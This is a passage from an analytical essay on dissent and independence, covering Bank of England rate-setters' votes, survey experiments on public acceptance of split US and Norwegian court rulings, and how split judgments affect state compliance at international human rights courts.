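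Buiter's record is the most useful of these for judging whether a member decides each case on its merits. He dissented in nearly half of his votes, almost equally in both directions. Neither a fixed preference for low rates nor a wish to please a government that always wanted them would produce that pattern. Julius may have been just as independent, but her fourteen dissents in one direction cannot establish it, for the same reason Miran's six could not.

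Harris and Spencer also tested a theory of dissent that Havrilesky and Schweitzer had developed for the FOMC in 1990. In this theory a member gets satisfaction from voting as she thinks right and discomfort from breaking ranks. She adds dissents until one more would bring as much discomfort as satisfaction:

$$U'(D) = V'(D)$$

Here $D$ is the number of her dissents, $U$ is the satisfaction they bring and $V$ is the discomfort. The theory assumes that governments lean towards inflationary policies and that people whose careers kept them close to government share that leaning, so it predicts that these people will dissent more for lower rates. To test this, Harris and Spencer counted the years each member had spent in universities, the Bank, commercial finance, government, industry and non-governmental organisations.

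Career background made a negligible difference, but the committee's own inflation forecast had a pronounced effect. Neither background nor the split between internal and external members could explain the stable differences that remained between individuals. At the Fed, Thornton and Wheelock found little connection between dissent and current inflation outside the late 1970s and early 1980s. This may be partly because rate-setters respond more to expected inflation than to current inflation.

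Firrell and Reinold, two economists at the Bank, found no sign that members split more when the outlook is uncertain. They measured each member's view of the economy by counting phrases such as "higher inflation" or "unemployment falling" in the member's speeches, and the committee's collective view from the minutes. They then estimated how far the two views explained each member's vote. They classed a period as uncertain if share options implied large price swings or if professional forecasters disagreed about economic growth.

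Dissents were no more common in uncertain periods than in calm ones. Firrell and Reinold offer an explanation based on a small model of voting. When the economy becomes harder to read, every member's estimate varies more from month to month. But if all members cope with this equally well, their estimates do not move further apart, and so neither do their votes. In the voting records, members put less weight on both their own and their colleagues' views when uncertainty was high, and the weight on their own views fell more.

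Firrell and Reinold also found that a member's vote always depended partly on what the rest of the committee thought. This is sensible, since colleagues know things that she does not, but it means that a unanimous vote by nine members is not nine separate pieces of evidence for the chosen rate. They add that they cannot rule out that members prefer being wrong with their colleagues to being right alone. Speeches are also an imperfect measure of private opinion, because members give them partly to defend their votes. Some of the match between speeches and votes may therefore come from members explaining what they had already decided.

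The VoxEU column goes further and argues that MPC members do not vote for the rate they want. It finds only one vote between late 1998 and the summer of 2007 for a rate more than a quarter of a point from the majority's. The Bank estimated at the time that raising the rate by a full point for a year would lower inflation by a little over 0.3 points at most. A quarter-point difference would therefore change inflation by less than 0.1 points, while the published forecast range for inflation was about six points wide. The members' speeches showed much larger differences of opinion. The column concludes that members vote to show the direction of their disagreement but not its size.

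It suggests some of the same reasons that Meade gave for the Fed, such as protecting the institution and supporting the majority. Members may also fear that an extreme vote would damage their reputations if they proved wrong, or they may want rates to move in small steps.

The last reason weakens the argument considerably. A member who wants a quarter-point cut today may want another at each of the next five meetings, and her disagreement with a colleague who wants none would then come to a point and a half. Readers can learn this from the members' signed paragraphs but not from a vote on one meeting's rate. In November 2025 Breeden and Taylor both voted to cut the rate from 4% to 3.75%, but they gave different reasons in their paragraphs. Breeden wanted to move cautiously and gather more evidence the following year. Taylor rejected the committee's central forecast, thought rates would have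 to end up lower than others supposed, and expected more cuts soon.

### Being predictable and being independent

Named votes and reasons made the December 2025 cut easier to foresee, which is useful to investors but does not show whether the Bank is independent. A committee that always obeyed the prime minister would also be predictable to anyone who knew what the prime minister wanted. To judge independence, an outsider needs votes that someone with power over the members would have disliked.

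Harris and Spencer found no support in their estimates for the suggestion, which they cite from a commentator writing in 2000, that voting for lower rates might help a member secure reappointment. They also point to King, who had cast more dissents for higher rates than anyone else by the time the government made him Governor. His promotion shows that a long record of such dissents did not prevent a member from becoming Governor, though one case cannot prove that governments never mind them.

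The interest rate rise of November 2026 is a more recent test of independence. The Business Times called the inflation outlook behind it a blow to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had been trying to ease the cost of living. A rise also makes many mortgages more expensive. All nine members voted for it, including Dhingra and Taylor, who had dissented in favour of a cut in February. A member who wanted to keep government borrowing cheap could easily have voted for no change, as both had done in September. The pressure was milder than what Lisa Cook faced at the Fed, so the vote is weaker evidence of independence.

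The signed paragraphs also let readers check whether members change their votes for the reasons they gave in advance. In July 2026 Lombardelli voted to leave interest rates unchanged, but wrote that policy would have to respond if there were evidence of a risk of significant "second-round effects", meaning wage and price rises caused by the initial increase in energy costs. She named persistently higher energy prices as one possible source of that risk. Energy prices then rose further, and she voted to raise interest rates, as her paragraph had implied she would.

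Dhingra's case is less clear. In July she called a rise disproportionate and expected to learn more about energy and the next year's wages towards the end of 2026. The November *Monetary Policy Report* still found only limited evidence of knock-on effects on wages and other prices, but judged that the expected pressure was now enough to justify acting. That is nearer to the July position of Greene, Mann and Pill, who wanted to raise rates before second-round effects could take hold. Committee members are meant to be open to persuasion, but the tally would look much the same if Dhingra had given in to a growing minority. Because she signs her explanations, readers can at least compare her reasons in July and November.

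Publishing reasons has a drawback for the Bank, since some dissenters use them to say that its credibility is at risk. In July Mann argued that a rate rise would reinforce that credibility. In October she said that the Bank had been slow to reassure markets that it had a grip on inflation, and in November she was the member who voted for a half-point rise. An outsider who finds Mann persuasive will think her more independent and the Bank less credible. Members of the majority also appeal to credibility. Lombardelli opposed a cut in November 2025 partly because having to reverse it would damage the committee's credibility.

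These effects cannot be separated using market prices from November 2026. Economists had expected any dissenter to vote for no change, so Mann's vote for a larger rate rise was a surprise. The pound rose and two-year government bond yields went up by 0.05 percentage points. But the Bank also warned that another rate rise was likely unless the conflict ended, and that warning would have pushed both up.

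### What changes when a central bank leaves out the names

Other central banks publish less. The Reserve Bank of Australia publishes how many members voted each way but not their names. The European Central Bank publishes an account of its discussions without individual votes. The Bank of Canada's Governing Council decides by consensus, so there is normally no vote to publish.

The usual argument for keeping ECB votes private is that most members of the Governing Council head national central banks. If their votes were public, politicians and newspapers at home could press them to put their own country's interests ahead of the euro area's. Iaryczower and colleagues found signs that regional bank presidents in the United States played to a local audience once the Fed's discussions became public, which suggests that the worry is reasonable. Consensus also lets the governor explain one decision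 on behalf of everybody, but outsiders cannot tell easy agreement from a compromise that several members disliked.

A tally without names gives investors most of what they need. The gap between the average vote and the decision depends on how many members wanted each rate, not on who they were, so an outsider could calculate every figure in that column from anonymous votes, provided the bank published the rates the dissenters preferred. But withholding names removes most of the evidence about individuals. Without them, outsiders could not have known that the same four members wanted a cut in November 2025 and February 2026, that Bailey was the member to watch, or that Dhingra and Taylor had moved from wanting a cut to wanting a rise.

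An invented example shows how much information is lost when names are withheld. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that one member of a nine-person board is compliant, meaning she always votes with the majority. If she is independent, she dissents a quarter of the time. Her eight colleagues each dissent a quarter of the time too, and all nine members decide separately. The board then splits 8–1.

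| What the bank publishes | Probability that she is independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The 8–1 tally only | 0.46 |
| The names, and she dissented | 1.00 |
| The names, and somebody else dissented | 0.43 |

The anonymous tally slightly lowers the outsider's estimate of the members' independence, because one dissent among nine people is fewer than he would expect if all of them were independent. He would need the dissenter's name to clear her of suspicion.

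Withholding names also protects the dissenter, because a finance minister who wanted to punish her would learn as little from the tally as an outsider does. Anonymity therefore makes independence safer but harder to prove. If members are likely to lose their jobs over a vote, hiding names may be the only way to get honest votes, whereas publishing them does more good when members are secure but outsiders doubt their independence. Anonymity protects members only when the board is divided, since a 9–0 tally shows how everyone voted.

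There is little evidence on whether naming dissenters or withholding their names makes a central bank more credible. Comparing countries is unlikely to help much, because a bank whose members already feel secure may be more willing to name them, so its good reputation could be either the cause or the result of its openness. The closest thing to direct evidence is still Madeira and Madeira's finding that split votes at the Fed did not move long-term inflation expectations, but the Fed named its dissenters throughout.

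A change within one bank would be easier to interpret. The Bank of England already published members' votes by name, and in November 2025 it began publishing their reasons too. Once there are enough split decisions from before and after that date, economists could compare how long-term inflation expectations respond to them in each period. They would also have to allow for the Iran war, which began a few months later.

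## Experiments on public reactions to divided court rulings

Courts rely on others to carry out their rulings, so judges have long worried about whether the public will accept them. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Salamone (2011) recounts in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* that Chief Justice Earl Warren already had at least five of the nine votes, but worked to make the decision unanimous because he feared that a dissent would encourage white southerners to resist it. Chief Justice John Roberts has also sought consensus. According to ABA Journal, he believes closely divided decisions make it harder for the public to see the Court as nonpartisan.

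Other judges think that open disagreement can strengthen a court. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) cites Justice William Brennan among those who argue that dissent makes a court more democratic by bringing different viewpoints into its deliberations. This argument relies on procedural justice, people's sense of whether a decision was reached fairly. Someone who loses a case may accept the result more readily if a dissent shows that the judges heard her side.

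Some judges have warned against dissent while dissenting. Justice Edward White wrote in an 1895 dissent that an elaborate dissent could only "weaken the effect of the opinion of the majority". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which settled a presidential election, warned that a split decision could undermine public confidence in the Court. If they believed what they wrote, they dissented despite expecting to harm their own court, which is some evidence that they were voting on the merits.

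There was little evidence on how the public reacts to divided rulings. The political scientist Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls from before and after 18 Supreme Court decisions and found in 1987 that unanimity made no difference, but only two of the decisions were unanimous. Split decisions also tend to concern harder questions, so comparing public reactions to real rulings mixes the effect of the vote with that of the subject. Researchers therefore turned to experiments in which they describe the same ruling to everyone but randomly vary what they say about the vote.

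### Florida ballots and California students

James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence published the first of these experiments in 2005. They asked a random sample of people what should happen to the disputed Florida ballots from the 2000 election, then described an imaginary decision that went against each person's wishes. People who wanted the ballots destroyed were told the ballots would be available for counting, and people who wanted them preserved were told nobody would be allowed to count them. Some were told that the judges had nearly all agreed, and others that they had split along party lines. How the judges were said to have voted had little effect on whether people accepted the decision.

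Critics objected that views about the 2000 election were too fixed for anything about the court's vote to change them. According to Salamone's account of the wording, the experiment also compared a nearly unanimous decision with one that had a large partisan split. Both decisions included dissent, so the experiment could not show how people react to dissent as opposed to none.

James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott (2009) chose topics less tied to one event. They gave political science students at the University of California, Davis, mock newspaper articles about invented Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. Each article varied which side won, whether the Court was unanimous or narrowly divided, and whether it followed or overruled its earlier decisions. On all three topics, students who already leaned towards the Court's position supported a ruling more strongly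 if it was unanimous.

Bentsen writes that unanimity also increased support among students who opposed the ruling, while Salamone writes that it did not. These students matter most to a court worried about resistance. Bentsen and Salamone may be referring to different questions, since the researchers asked students both whether they agreed with a ruling and whether they accepted it as final.

Salamone also objects that the articles described both the vote and the treatment of precedent, so students may have reacted to the combination. This is a fairly minor problem because the researchers varied the two separately. The average effect of unanimity across the articles is still a fair estimate, although it might differ for a ruling that did not mention precedent. The use of students is a more serious problem, because people who study politics may have learned to attach more meaning to a Supreme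 Court vote than other people do.

### Does one dissent matter as much as four?

Warren wanted no dissents in *Brown*, whereas many modern commentators object mainly to 5–4 decisions. To distinguish these concerns, Salamone surveyed 600 Americans from a nationally representative online panel. Each read that the Supreme Court had recently ruled on same-sex unions, on whether employers may read text messages on company phones, and on whether people must try mediation or arbitration before suing over a contract. Participants learned only afterwards that the rulings were invented. For each ruling, the text gave the vote as unanimous, 8–1 or 5–4, or did not mention it.

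The three subjects differed in salience, or how much they mattered to the public. Before reading about the rulings, roughly seven in ten participants held strong views on same-sex unions, half on employee privacy and a quarter on contract disputes. Salamone expected people with strong views to be hard to persuade, whatever the vote.

After each ruling, participants said whether they agreed with it. Those who disagreed said whether they still accepted it as the final word or wanted someone to challenge it. In every group, between 85% and 97% of people who had favoured the outcome beforehand accepted the ruling, so reading about the vote could not raise their acceptance much. For people who had opposed the outcome, the table shows the percentage-point change in acceptance compared with opponents who read nothing about the vote.

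| Ruling | Unanimous | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | +2.4 | −3.0 | +2.8 |
| Employee privacy | +9.1 | +13.5 | +14.1 |
| Contract disputes | +17.3* | +17.6* | +8.9 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Each group contained only 57 to 80 opponents, which gives standard errors of about 8 points, so a difference had to reach about 16 points to count as significant. Only the two large majorities on contract disputes produced differences that large. Salamone then reweighted the participants so that the groups he compared had similar politics, incomes, ages and opinions of the Court. The published article, *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone 2014), concludes that the vote did not matter for same-sex unions, that large majorities helped on contracts, and that dissent made opponents more willing to accept the privacy ruling.

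Only the privacy result supports the defenders of dissent, and it is weaker than it sounds. Before the reweighting, the gains from dissent could have been due to chance. Both gains were also measured against people who read nothing about the vote, but a court has to choose between publishing a dissent and presenting a united front. Among opponents of the privacy ruling, acceptance was only 5 points higher after a 5–4 vote than after a unanimous one, with a standard error of about 9 points.

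The dissertation's unadjusted results for the three rulings include 36 comparisons between a group that read about a vote and the group that did not. Three were significant, and we would expect about two if the vote had no effect. One of the three was also hard to explain, because supporters of the privacy ruling agreed with it more after reading about an 8–1 vote, but not significantly more after reading about a unanimous or 5–4 one.

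Salamone ran a similar experiment on the US courts of appeals and also varied whether the court had a liberal or a conservative reputation. He found no evidence that dissent made those courts' rulings easier to accept.

### Three invented rulings in Norway

Bentsen studied the question in Norway, where the Supreme Court is less political. An independent board ranks candidates for the court, and the justice ministry had never changed its order. The judges usually sit in panels of five, and about one in five decisions has a dissent. The court once shared Warren's fears. For more than four decades, largely out of concern for its reputation, it resisted proposals in parliament to publish the judges' individual opinions. It began publishing them in 1863.

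The 1,085 participants belonged to a panel drawn at random from Norway's population register. In November 2016 they first gave their opinions on three issues:

- **Asylum:** 39% thought that the children of illegal immigrants should be entitled to stay in Norway if their parents were deported, and 44% disagreed.
- **Workplace privacy:** 21% thought that employers should be allowed to read all messages on work phones, and 72% disagreed.
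- **Disputes between neighbours:** 91% thought that neighbours should have to try mediation before going to court, and 5% disagreed.

Participants also answered four questions about their diffuse support for the court, meaning lasting goodwill towards it that does not depend on approval of any one decision. They then read about three imaginary rulings. In the asylum case, they imagined that the Supreme Court had decided that the children should, or should not, be entitled to stay. One group read nothing about the vote, another read that the judges had decided "unanimously", and a third read that they had decided "by a bare majority of three against two judges". Everyone then rated how acceptable the decision would be.

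Bentsen estimated how the vote changed the probability $p$ that somebody accepted a ruling. For the asylum ruling, the result was

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.7 + 0.24\,U + 0.40\,D + 0.49\,S$$

where $U$ is 1 for people who read that the vote was unanimous, $D$ is 1 for people who read that it was 3–2, and $S$ is diffuse support. For a person with a score of 4 for diffuse support, the formula gives a 32% chance of accepting the ruling with no information about the vote, 38% after a unanimous vote and 42% after a 3–2 vote. Bentsen reports average increases of 5 points for unanimity and 9 points for dissent.

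The next table gives the estimates for all three rulings on the same scale as the formula. The last column is the effect of dissent minus the effect of unanimity.

| Ruling | Unanimous, against no information | 3–2, against no information | 3–2, against unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 0.24 | 0.40* | 0.16 |
| Workplace privacy | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Disputes between neighbours | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.07 |

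*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only the 3–2 vote on asylum had a significant effect. Dissent raised acceptance of the other two rulings by about 4 points, but this could easily be due to chance, as could all the effects of unanimity. Bentsen concludes that dissent can increase support for a court's decisions in politically salient cases.

His comparisons do not show that dissent works better than unanimity, because he tested each only against no information. One effect can be significant and another not, even though the two barely differ. Each estimate in the first two columns has a standard error of about 0.16, and the differences in the last column have about the same standard error if the three groups were of similar size. On asylum, dissent was therefore ahead of unanimity by 0.16, give or take 0.31. Acceptance after a 3–2 vote could have been anywhere from about 4 percentage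 points lower to about 11 points higher than after a unanimous vote. On disputes between neighbours, unanimity did slightly better.

The significant result is not very secure. An effect as large as the one on asylum would arise by chance about once in 80 tests. Bentsen made six comparisons, so the chance that at least one would look this strong is closer to 7%. The effect also appeared on the issue where his theory made it least likely, since people have firm views on asylum. He suggests that people who are deeply divided may expect judges to be divided too, or that Norwegians felt less strongly about asylum than Americans do about abortion. Either could be right, but he proposed both after seeing the result.

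The experiment is better evidence against the view that dissent does serious harm. On all three rulings, acceptance was higher after a 3–2 vote than with no information, and none of the three differences between a 3–2 vote and a unanimous one suggests a large loss of acceptance. These data give a Norwegian judge who wants to dissent little reason to keep quiet to protect the court's reputation.

### Did people think the divided court was fairer?

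Bentsen attributes the asylum result to procedural justice, but he did not measure it. After participants read about each ruling, he asked them only about its acceptability, not whether the judges had heard both sides or decided fairly. Salamone also inferred fairness from acceptance.

Dissent could raise acceptance for other reasons. An opponent of the ruling might be pleased that two judges shared her opinion, whatever she thought of the process. She might also hope that a 3–2 decision would not last. Or people may accept a ruling more readily if they know anything about the vote, because it reminds them that several judges considered the case. All six of Bentsen's estimates were positive, as were five of the six that Salamone found among opponents of the privacy and contract rulings and of same-sex unions after a unanimous or 5–4 vote, if the 8–1 votes are

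 set aside and the smallest gain, of 2.4 points, counts as zero. Most of these gains could be chance individually, but the pattern makes this last explanation worth testing.

If fairness explained the effect of dissent, dissent should matter most to the losing side, because winners rarely question the process. Bentsen reports that dissent helped among both supporters and opponents, but his second analysis, which separates the two groups, does not establish this. The effect among supporters was not significant by itself. The difference between the groups was not significant either, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

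The same analysis offers weak evidence for the fairness explanation. Among people who opposed the asylum ruling, a 3–2 vote raised acceptance by about 0.44 on the formula's scale, while a unanimous vote lowered it by about 0.06. Among supporters, the two votes had almost the same effect. The gap of 0.50 among opponents is only suggestive because its standard error is roughly 0.3, judging by the published figures. It matches what Salamone expected, and a larger study could test it directly by comparing how opponents of a ruling react to dissent and to unanimity.

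### How newspapers report split rulings

Participants in these experiments learned only the vote. Outside an experiment, people usually hear about a dissent through the press, along with the dissenter's criticism of the majority, which can be severe. Ulman (2025), in *A Crisis of Consensus*, quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in a 2023 case against Harvard, in which she warned that the majority was encouraging a suspicion that the Court's principles came from individual justices and not from the law. A reader persuaded by that dissent would trust the majority less, even if the hearing had been fair.

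Split decisions also get more attention. Salamone examined which Supreme Court decisions between 1953 and 1995 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. He controlled for other things that make a case newsworthy, such as its subject, whether the Court struck down a law, and whether the paper had covered the lawyers' arguments. A 5–4 decision had about an 18% chance of reaching the front page, compared with 10% for a unanimous one.

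Much of the extra attention that closely divided rulings receive is unfavourable. Salamone estimated that, in a separate set of decisions from 1994 to 2004, a 5–4 ruling drew 2.15 newspaper editorials on average and an 8–1 ruling drew 1.22. The 8–1 rulings drew about a fifth as many critical editorials as the 5–4 rulings, but nearly the same number of favourable ones.

Two of his examples show how the vote can affect the amount of coverage. In 2002 the *New York Times* called *Branch v. Smith*, a dispute over Mississippi's electoral districts, the most political case since *Bush v. Gore*. After the Court decided it by a large majority, the paper gave the ruling two sentences at the end of an article about another case. The national press had shown little interest in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) before the Court ruled, 5–4, that a city could take people's homes for economic development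 if it paid them. Fifteen of the 23 newspapers in the data then published editorials about the ruling, and 13 of those were critical.

Zilis (2017), in *The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus*, took a random sample of prominent decisions between 1981 and 2007 and asked two people to rate how far the coverage in three newspapers supported the majority. After allowing for differences between the cases, he estimated that coverage was favourable 79% of the time for unanimous decisions and 58% for 5–4 ones. Direct quotations from the majority opinion made up about 8% of the text for unanimous decisions and 3% for 5–4 ones, or about 448 and 168 words of the roughly 5,600 written about a typical prominent ruling.

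Part of this gap comes from how Zilis measured support. His raters considered how much space an article gave to the majority's arguments and how much to the dissenters', and a unanimous decision has no dissenters to quote. But the measure still describes what readers see. A more serious problem is that unanimous decisions may be better law, or at least easier to defend, and so deserve more favorable coverage. Controls for the type of case cannot rule this out.

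Zilis tested whether coverage changes opinions using a real decision, *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), in which the Court ruled that a university that paid the printing costs of other student publications could not refuse to pay those of a student religious magazine. Participants recruited from an online marketplace read nearly identical articles that described the decision as either praised by supporters or criticised by opponents. Those who read about praise supported the decision significantly more. People with greater goodwill towards the Court were also more supportive, but only if they had read about praise.

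Zilis concludes that unanimity increases public support by attracting favourable coverage. He tested the effect of unanimity on coverage and the effect of coverage on support separately, so no participant read about both a split vote and the coverage that would have followed it. Still, his argument explains how experiments that told participants only about the vote could find little harm from dissent even if judges are right to fear it. Someone who learns only that the vote was 5–4 may think that both sides were heard, but may decide that the wrong side won after reading the dissenters' best arguments.

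Public support for gay rights fell after *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law against gay sex. Researchers cited by Salamone attribute this partly to the extensive coverage of Justice Antonin Scalia's bitter dissent, although a backlash against the decision itself could also have caused the fall.

The newspaper evidence is also getting old, since Zilis's sample ends in 2007. *Supreme Court Legitimacy in a New Media Era* (Wedeking and Zilis 2026) describes newer kinds of media as now dominant. A split vote may matter less to an outlet that would have attacked or defended the ruling anyway.

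### Why the experiments disagree

Salience accounts for some of the conflict between the experiments. People who have barely thought about contract disputes may treat a unanimous court as a panel of experts and defer to it. People who care moderately about an issue may also care whether their side was heard, while people with fixed opinions ignore the vote. This explanation fits Salamone's results reasonably well, but not the Norwegian asylum result or Zink and colleagues' finding that unanimity helped on abortion as well as bankruptcy. Researchers also decide for themselves which issues count as highly salient, so they can easily reclassify an issue to make a result fit the theory. For example, the Norwegian result supports the theory if asylum counts as moderately salient.

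Prior agreement with a ruling matters far more than the vote in every experiment that measured it. In Bentsen's group with no information about the vote, acceptance of the asylum ruling was 53 points lower among opponents than among supporters. The gaps for the other two rulings were 61 and 68 points. A 9-point effect from dissent is small by comparison, and an experiment that recruited more opponents could reach a different average result.

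Diffuse support, or general regard for the court, matters too. Among opponents of the asylum ruling, acceptance was almost 50 points higher for people with the highest regard for the court than for those with the lowest. This may explain why dissent did no harm in Norway, where the legal system is highly trusted. Americans once gave their Supreme Court similar goodwill across party lines, but Davis and Hitt (2026) find in *Supremely Polarizing* that Republicans and Democrats now see it very differently. Experiments from 2005 to 2014 may therefore be a poor guide to how Americans would react today.

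A split along party lines also differs from an ordinary disagreement. An American who reads that a ruling was 5–4 may assume that the justices voted by party, even if the text does not mention parties, while a Norwegian who reads that a vote was 3–2 has no particular reason to think so. Salamone's participants could have read the same words as a sign of open debate or of partisanship, depending on what they already thought of the justices, and the two reactions would partly cancel out in the average.

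The studies also worded the outcome question differently. Salamone asked Americans who disagreed with a ruling whether they accepted it as the final word or wanted somebody to challenge it. Bentsen thought Norwegians would see no way to challenge a Supreme Court decision, so he asked how acceptable the decision would be. His question is closer to asking whether people like the decision, which may be one reason prior agreement affected the answers so strongly.

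Most of these studies used invented rulings, which make it easy to vary the vote but tell people nothing about the judges' reasoning. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) instead

 uses three experiments based on real Supreme Court material to ask whether unanimity makes a ruling, and the Court itself, more legitimate in the public's eyes. Its subtitle, *The Limits of Consensus for Supreme Court Legitimacy*, suggests a sceptical answer.

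### Accepting a ruling and trusting the judges

None of the vote experiments asked participants whether they believed the judges had decided on the merits. Acceptance of a ruling is a poor measure of that belief. A person may accept a ruling from judges she considers partisan because she thinks somebody has to have the last word, or find a ruling unacceptable even though she thinks the judges were completely independent. Whether a government obeys a divided court is a separate question, since officials may comply with a ruling the public rejects.

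Bentsen came closest to asking about judicial independence with one of his questions about diffuse support, which asked whether the Supreme Court's decisions "consistently favor some groups more than others". But participants answered it before they read about any vote, so their answers cannot show whether dissent changed their minds. Asking it again afterwards would have added one question per participant.

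In the Florida ballot experiment, telling people that the judges had split along party lines hardly changed how many accepted the decision, even though it gave them a direct reason to doubt the judges' independence. Perhaps participants already assumed that the judges were partisan. Or they may have come to doubt the judges but accepted the decision anyway. In that case, a court could lose its reputation for independence without any fall in acceptance that would reveal the loss.

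In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll published in 2007, fewer than half of Americans knew that a 5–4 Supreme Court decision carries the same legal weight as a unanimous one. People could therefore see a 5–4 ruling as less binding without thinking any worse of the judges, and an experiment that measured only acceptance would record their mistake about the law as a loss of trust in the court.

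## International courts: compliance with split judgments and pressure on judges

International human rights courts rule against governments but have few ways to make them comply. Compliance is a more practical test of a split judgment than the survey answers in the experiments on public reactions. The political scientists Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen (2020) used the records of two such courts to ask whether governments carry out split judgments less often, or more slowly, than unanimous ones. Many international judges also need governments' support to win another term, so their courts are a good place to study how a published vote can harm the judge who casts it.

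### How a dissent could weaken a judgment

A government that loses in a human rights court usually has opponents at home who want it to comply, such as campaign groups, opposition politicians or officials in another ministry. The judgment helps them because they can say the law is on their side. Naurin and Stiansen argue that a dissent makes this claim less convincing. People find it harder to believe that the law required the result when some of the judges read the law differently. A dissent can do this damage even if it pushed the majority to write a better judgment, because more people notice a split than study the reasoning.

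Politicians and judges have cited dissents as grounds for resisting international judgments. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. Lord Scott later told the House of Lords that five of the 17 judges had dissented and that he found them far more convincing than the majority. Norwegian politicians who opposed a change in the law after *Folgerø v. Norway* stressed that the Court had decided the case by one vote. In 2015 one of Italy's highest courts held that Italian judges had to follow only the European Court's settled case law, and it listed well-argued dissents among the signs that a point was not settled. The Italian decision is stronger evidence that dissents matter, because it made them a formal reason for not following a judgment, whereas the British and Norwegian politicians would probably have opposed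 the rulings anyway.

### Orders from the Inter-American Court

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has seven judges and hears cases against states in the Americas that have accepted its authority. When it finds a violation, it orders specific remedies, such as compensation, a new law or the prosecution of those responsible. It then holds hearings to check whether the state has carried out each one. Naurin and Stiansen collected 1,272 of these orders, from 138 judgments against 21 states. They counted a state as complying when the Court ruled that it had fully carried out the order, and by that measure states complied with 55% of the orders.

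The researchers recorded a dissent if any judge had voted against the particular order. They left out three dissents by judges who wanted a stronger remedy, since those gave the state no argument for doing less. That left 80 split orders. They then estimated the probability $p$ that a state complied:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma X + f(t) + u_j + v_c$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the order drew a dissent, $X$ is the other measured features of the case, and $f(t)$ accounts for how long the state had to comply. The terms $u_j$ and $v_c$ account for differences in compliance between judgments and between countries due to unmeasured factors.

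Among orders of the same type, compliance was significantly lower after a dissent. In the full model, the average predicted probability of compliance was 0.56 for a unanimous order and 0.24 for a split one. Dissent made no significant difference in a model with no other variables, but that model did not account for the type of order. Most split orders were for money, and states pay more readily than they do most other things. They had fully carried out 71% of the orders to pay, compared with 24% of the orders to change a law and 15% of those requiring action by prosecutors or courts.

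The gap is very large, but there are good reasons to doubt that dissent caused all of it. The 80 split orders came from only 11 judgments against six states. Orders in the same judgment share a government, a subject and mostly the same judges, so the evidence is closer to 11 cases than 80.

A bigger problem is who dissented. A state with no judge of its own on the bench could appoint one for the case, and these temporary judges wrote the dissents in eight of the ten cases that had any. A government determined to resist might be more likely both to appoint a judge who would dissent and to ignore the order. The dissent would then result from the government's resistance rather than cause it. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica*, one of the Court's regular judges dissented over when human life begins. Costa Ricans were divided over the same question, so a unanimous judgment would probably have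 met resistance too.

Naurin and Stiansen tried to allow for this by measuring how hard each state had fought before the ruling. They counted its preliminary objections, which are attempts to stop the Court from considering the case, and noted whether it had appointed a judge and whether it had admitted responsibility. The gap remained, but no judge dissented from an order in any case where the state had admitted responsibility, so the data cannot show how a cooperative government reacts to a split.

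The researchers also calculated that an unmeasured factor would make the effect of dissent statistically insignificant, even by a lenient standard, if it had a correlation of only 0.15 with both dissent and compliance after allowing for everything they had measured. Public hostility to a ruling could easily be such a factor. The researchers accept that readers should be cautious about calling the relationship causal.

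### Delays at the European Court of Human Rights

The European data set is much larger and shows a smaller effect. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg usually sits in panels of seven, and its most important cases go to a Grand Chamber of 17. A judge from the state being sued always takes part. If the court finds a violation, a committee of government representatives monitors whether the state has dealt with it and closes the case once satisfied.

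Naurin and Stiansen studied 3,735 judgments up to June 2016. They used only the first judgment to identify each problem in each country, because the committee groups later cases on that problem with it. States had complied with 2,474 of the judgments. In 425, at least one judge had dissented in the state's favour.

Since European states often comply eventually, the researchers measured how long they took, using what statisticians call a Cox model:

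$$h(t) = h_{0s}(t)\,e^{\beta D + \gamma X}$$

The left side is the rate at which states comply on day $t$ with judgments they have not yet carried out. Each state $s$ has its own baseline $h_{0s}(t)$, so the model compares split and unanimous judgments against the same country. A negative $\beta$ means a dissent slows compliance.

| Dissents in the state's favour | Average extra time to comply |
|---|---|
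| At least one judge | about 5 months |
| At least one judge from another country | 6.3 months |
| Three of the seven judges | nearly 8 months |
| Three of the six judges from other countries | about 11 months |

States took a median of about 51 months to comply, so even an 11-month delay is moderate. The figures for three dissenters come from a trend fitted to all the judgments, not from a direct comparison of 4–3 decisions with unanimous ones.

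The relationship between dissents and compliance became slightly stronger when the researchers ignored the judge from the state concerned, which fits poorly with the idea that dissents matter only because they reveal a government's own resistance. Hard cases could still explain the relationship, because judges from any country may split when the law is unclear or the subject is contentious, and governments may also need longer to respond to such rulings. The researchers controlled for the measures each judgment required, the rights involved, how far it developed the law and whether the Grand Chamber decided it. These controls capture much of what makes a case hard, but probably not all of it.

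The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Judges who expect a government to resist may work harder for unanimity, as Earl Warren did in *Brown*. Unanimous judgments would then include some of the hardest to enforce, and the comparison would understate the harm dissent does to compliance.

The way judges are assigned could in principle show whether dissent itself slows compliance. Some judges dissent far more readily than others, and the judges from other countries join a panel largely by rotation or by lot. If compliance were slower when panels had more dissent-prone judges, in otherwise similar cases, the difficulty of the cases could not explain the delay. The researchers tried this test, but the make-up of a panel predicted dissent too weakly to give a reliable answer.

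Neither dataset shows why governments comply less or later. Nobody asked campaigners, officials or voters whether a split made them doubt that the judges decided on the merits. A government may believe the majority was entirely independent and still use the dissent as an excuse to delay, so a delay alone doesn't show that dissent lowers a court's credibility.

### What forbidding published dissents would cost

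Many courts keep disagreement secret. The constitutional courts of France and Austria publish no dissents, as Naurin notes, and supreme courts in western Europe commonly prohibit publishing them. Russia restricted the publication of dissents from its Constitutional Court so that opponents could not use them as arguments for disobeying the court.

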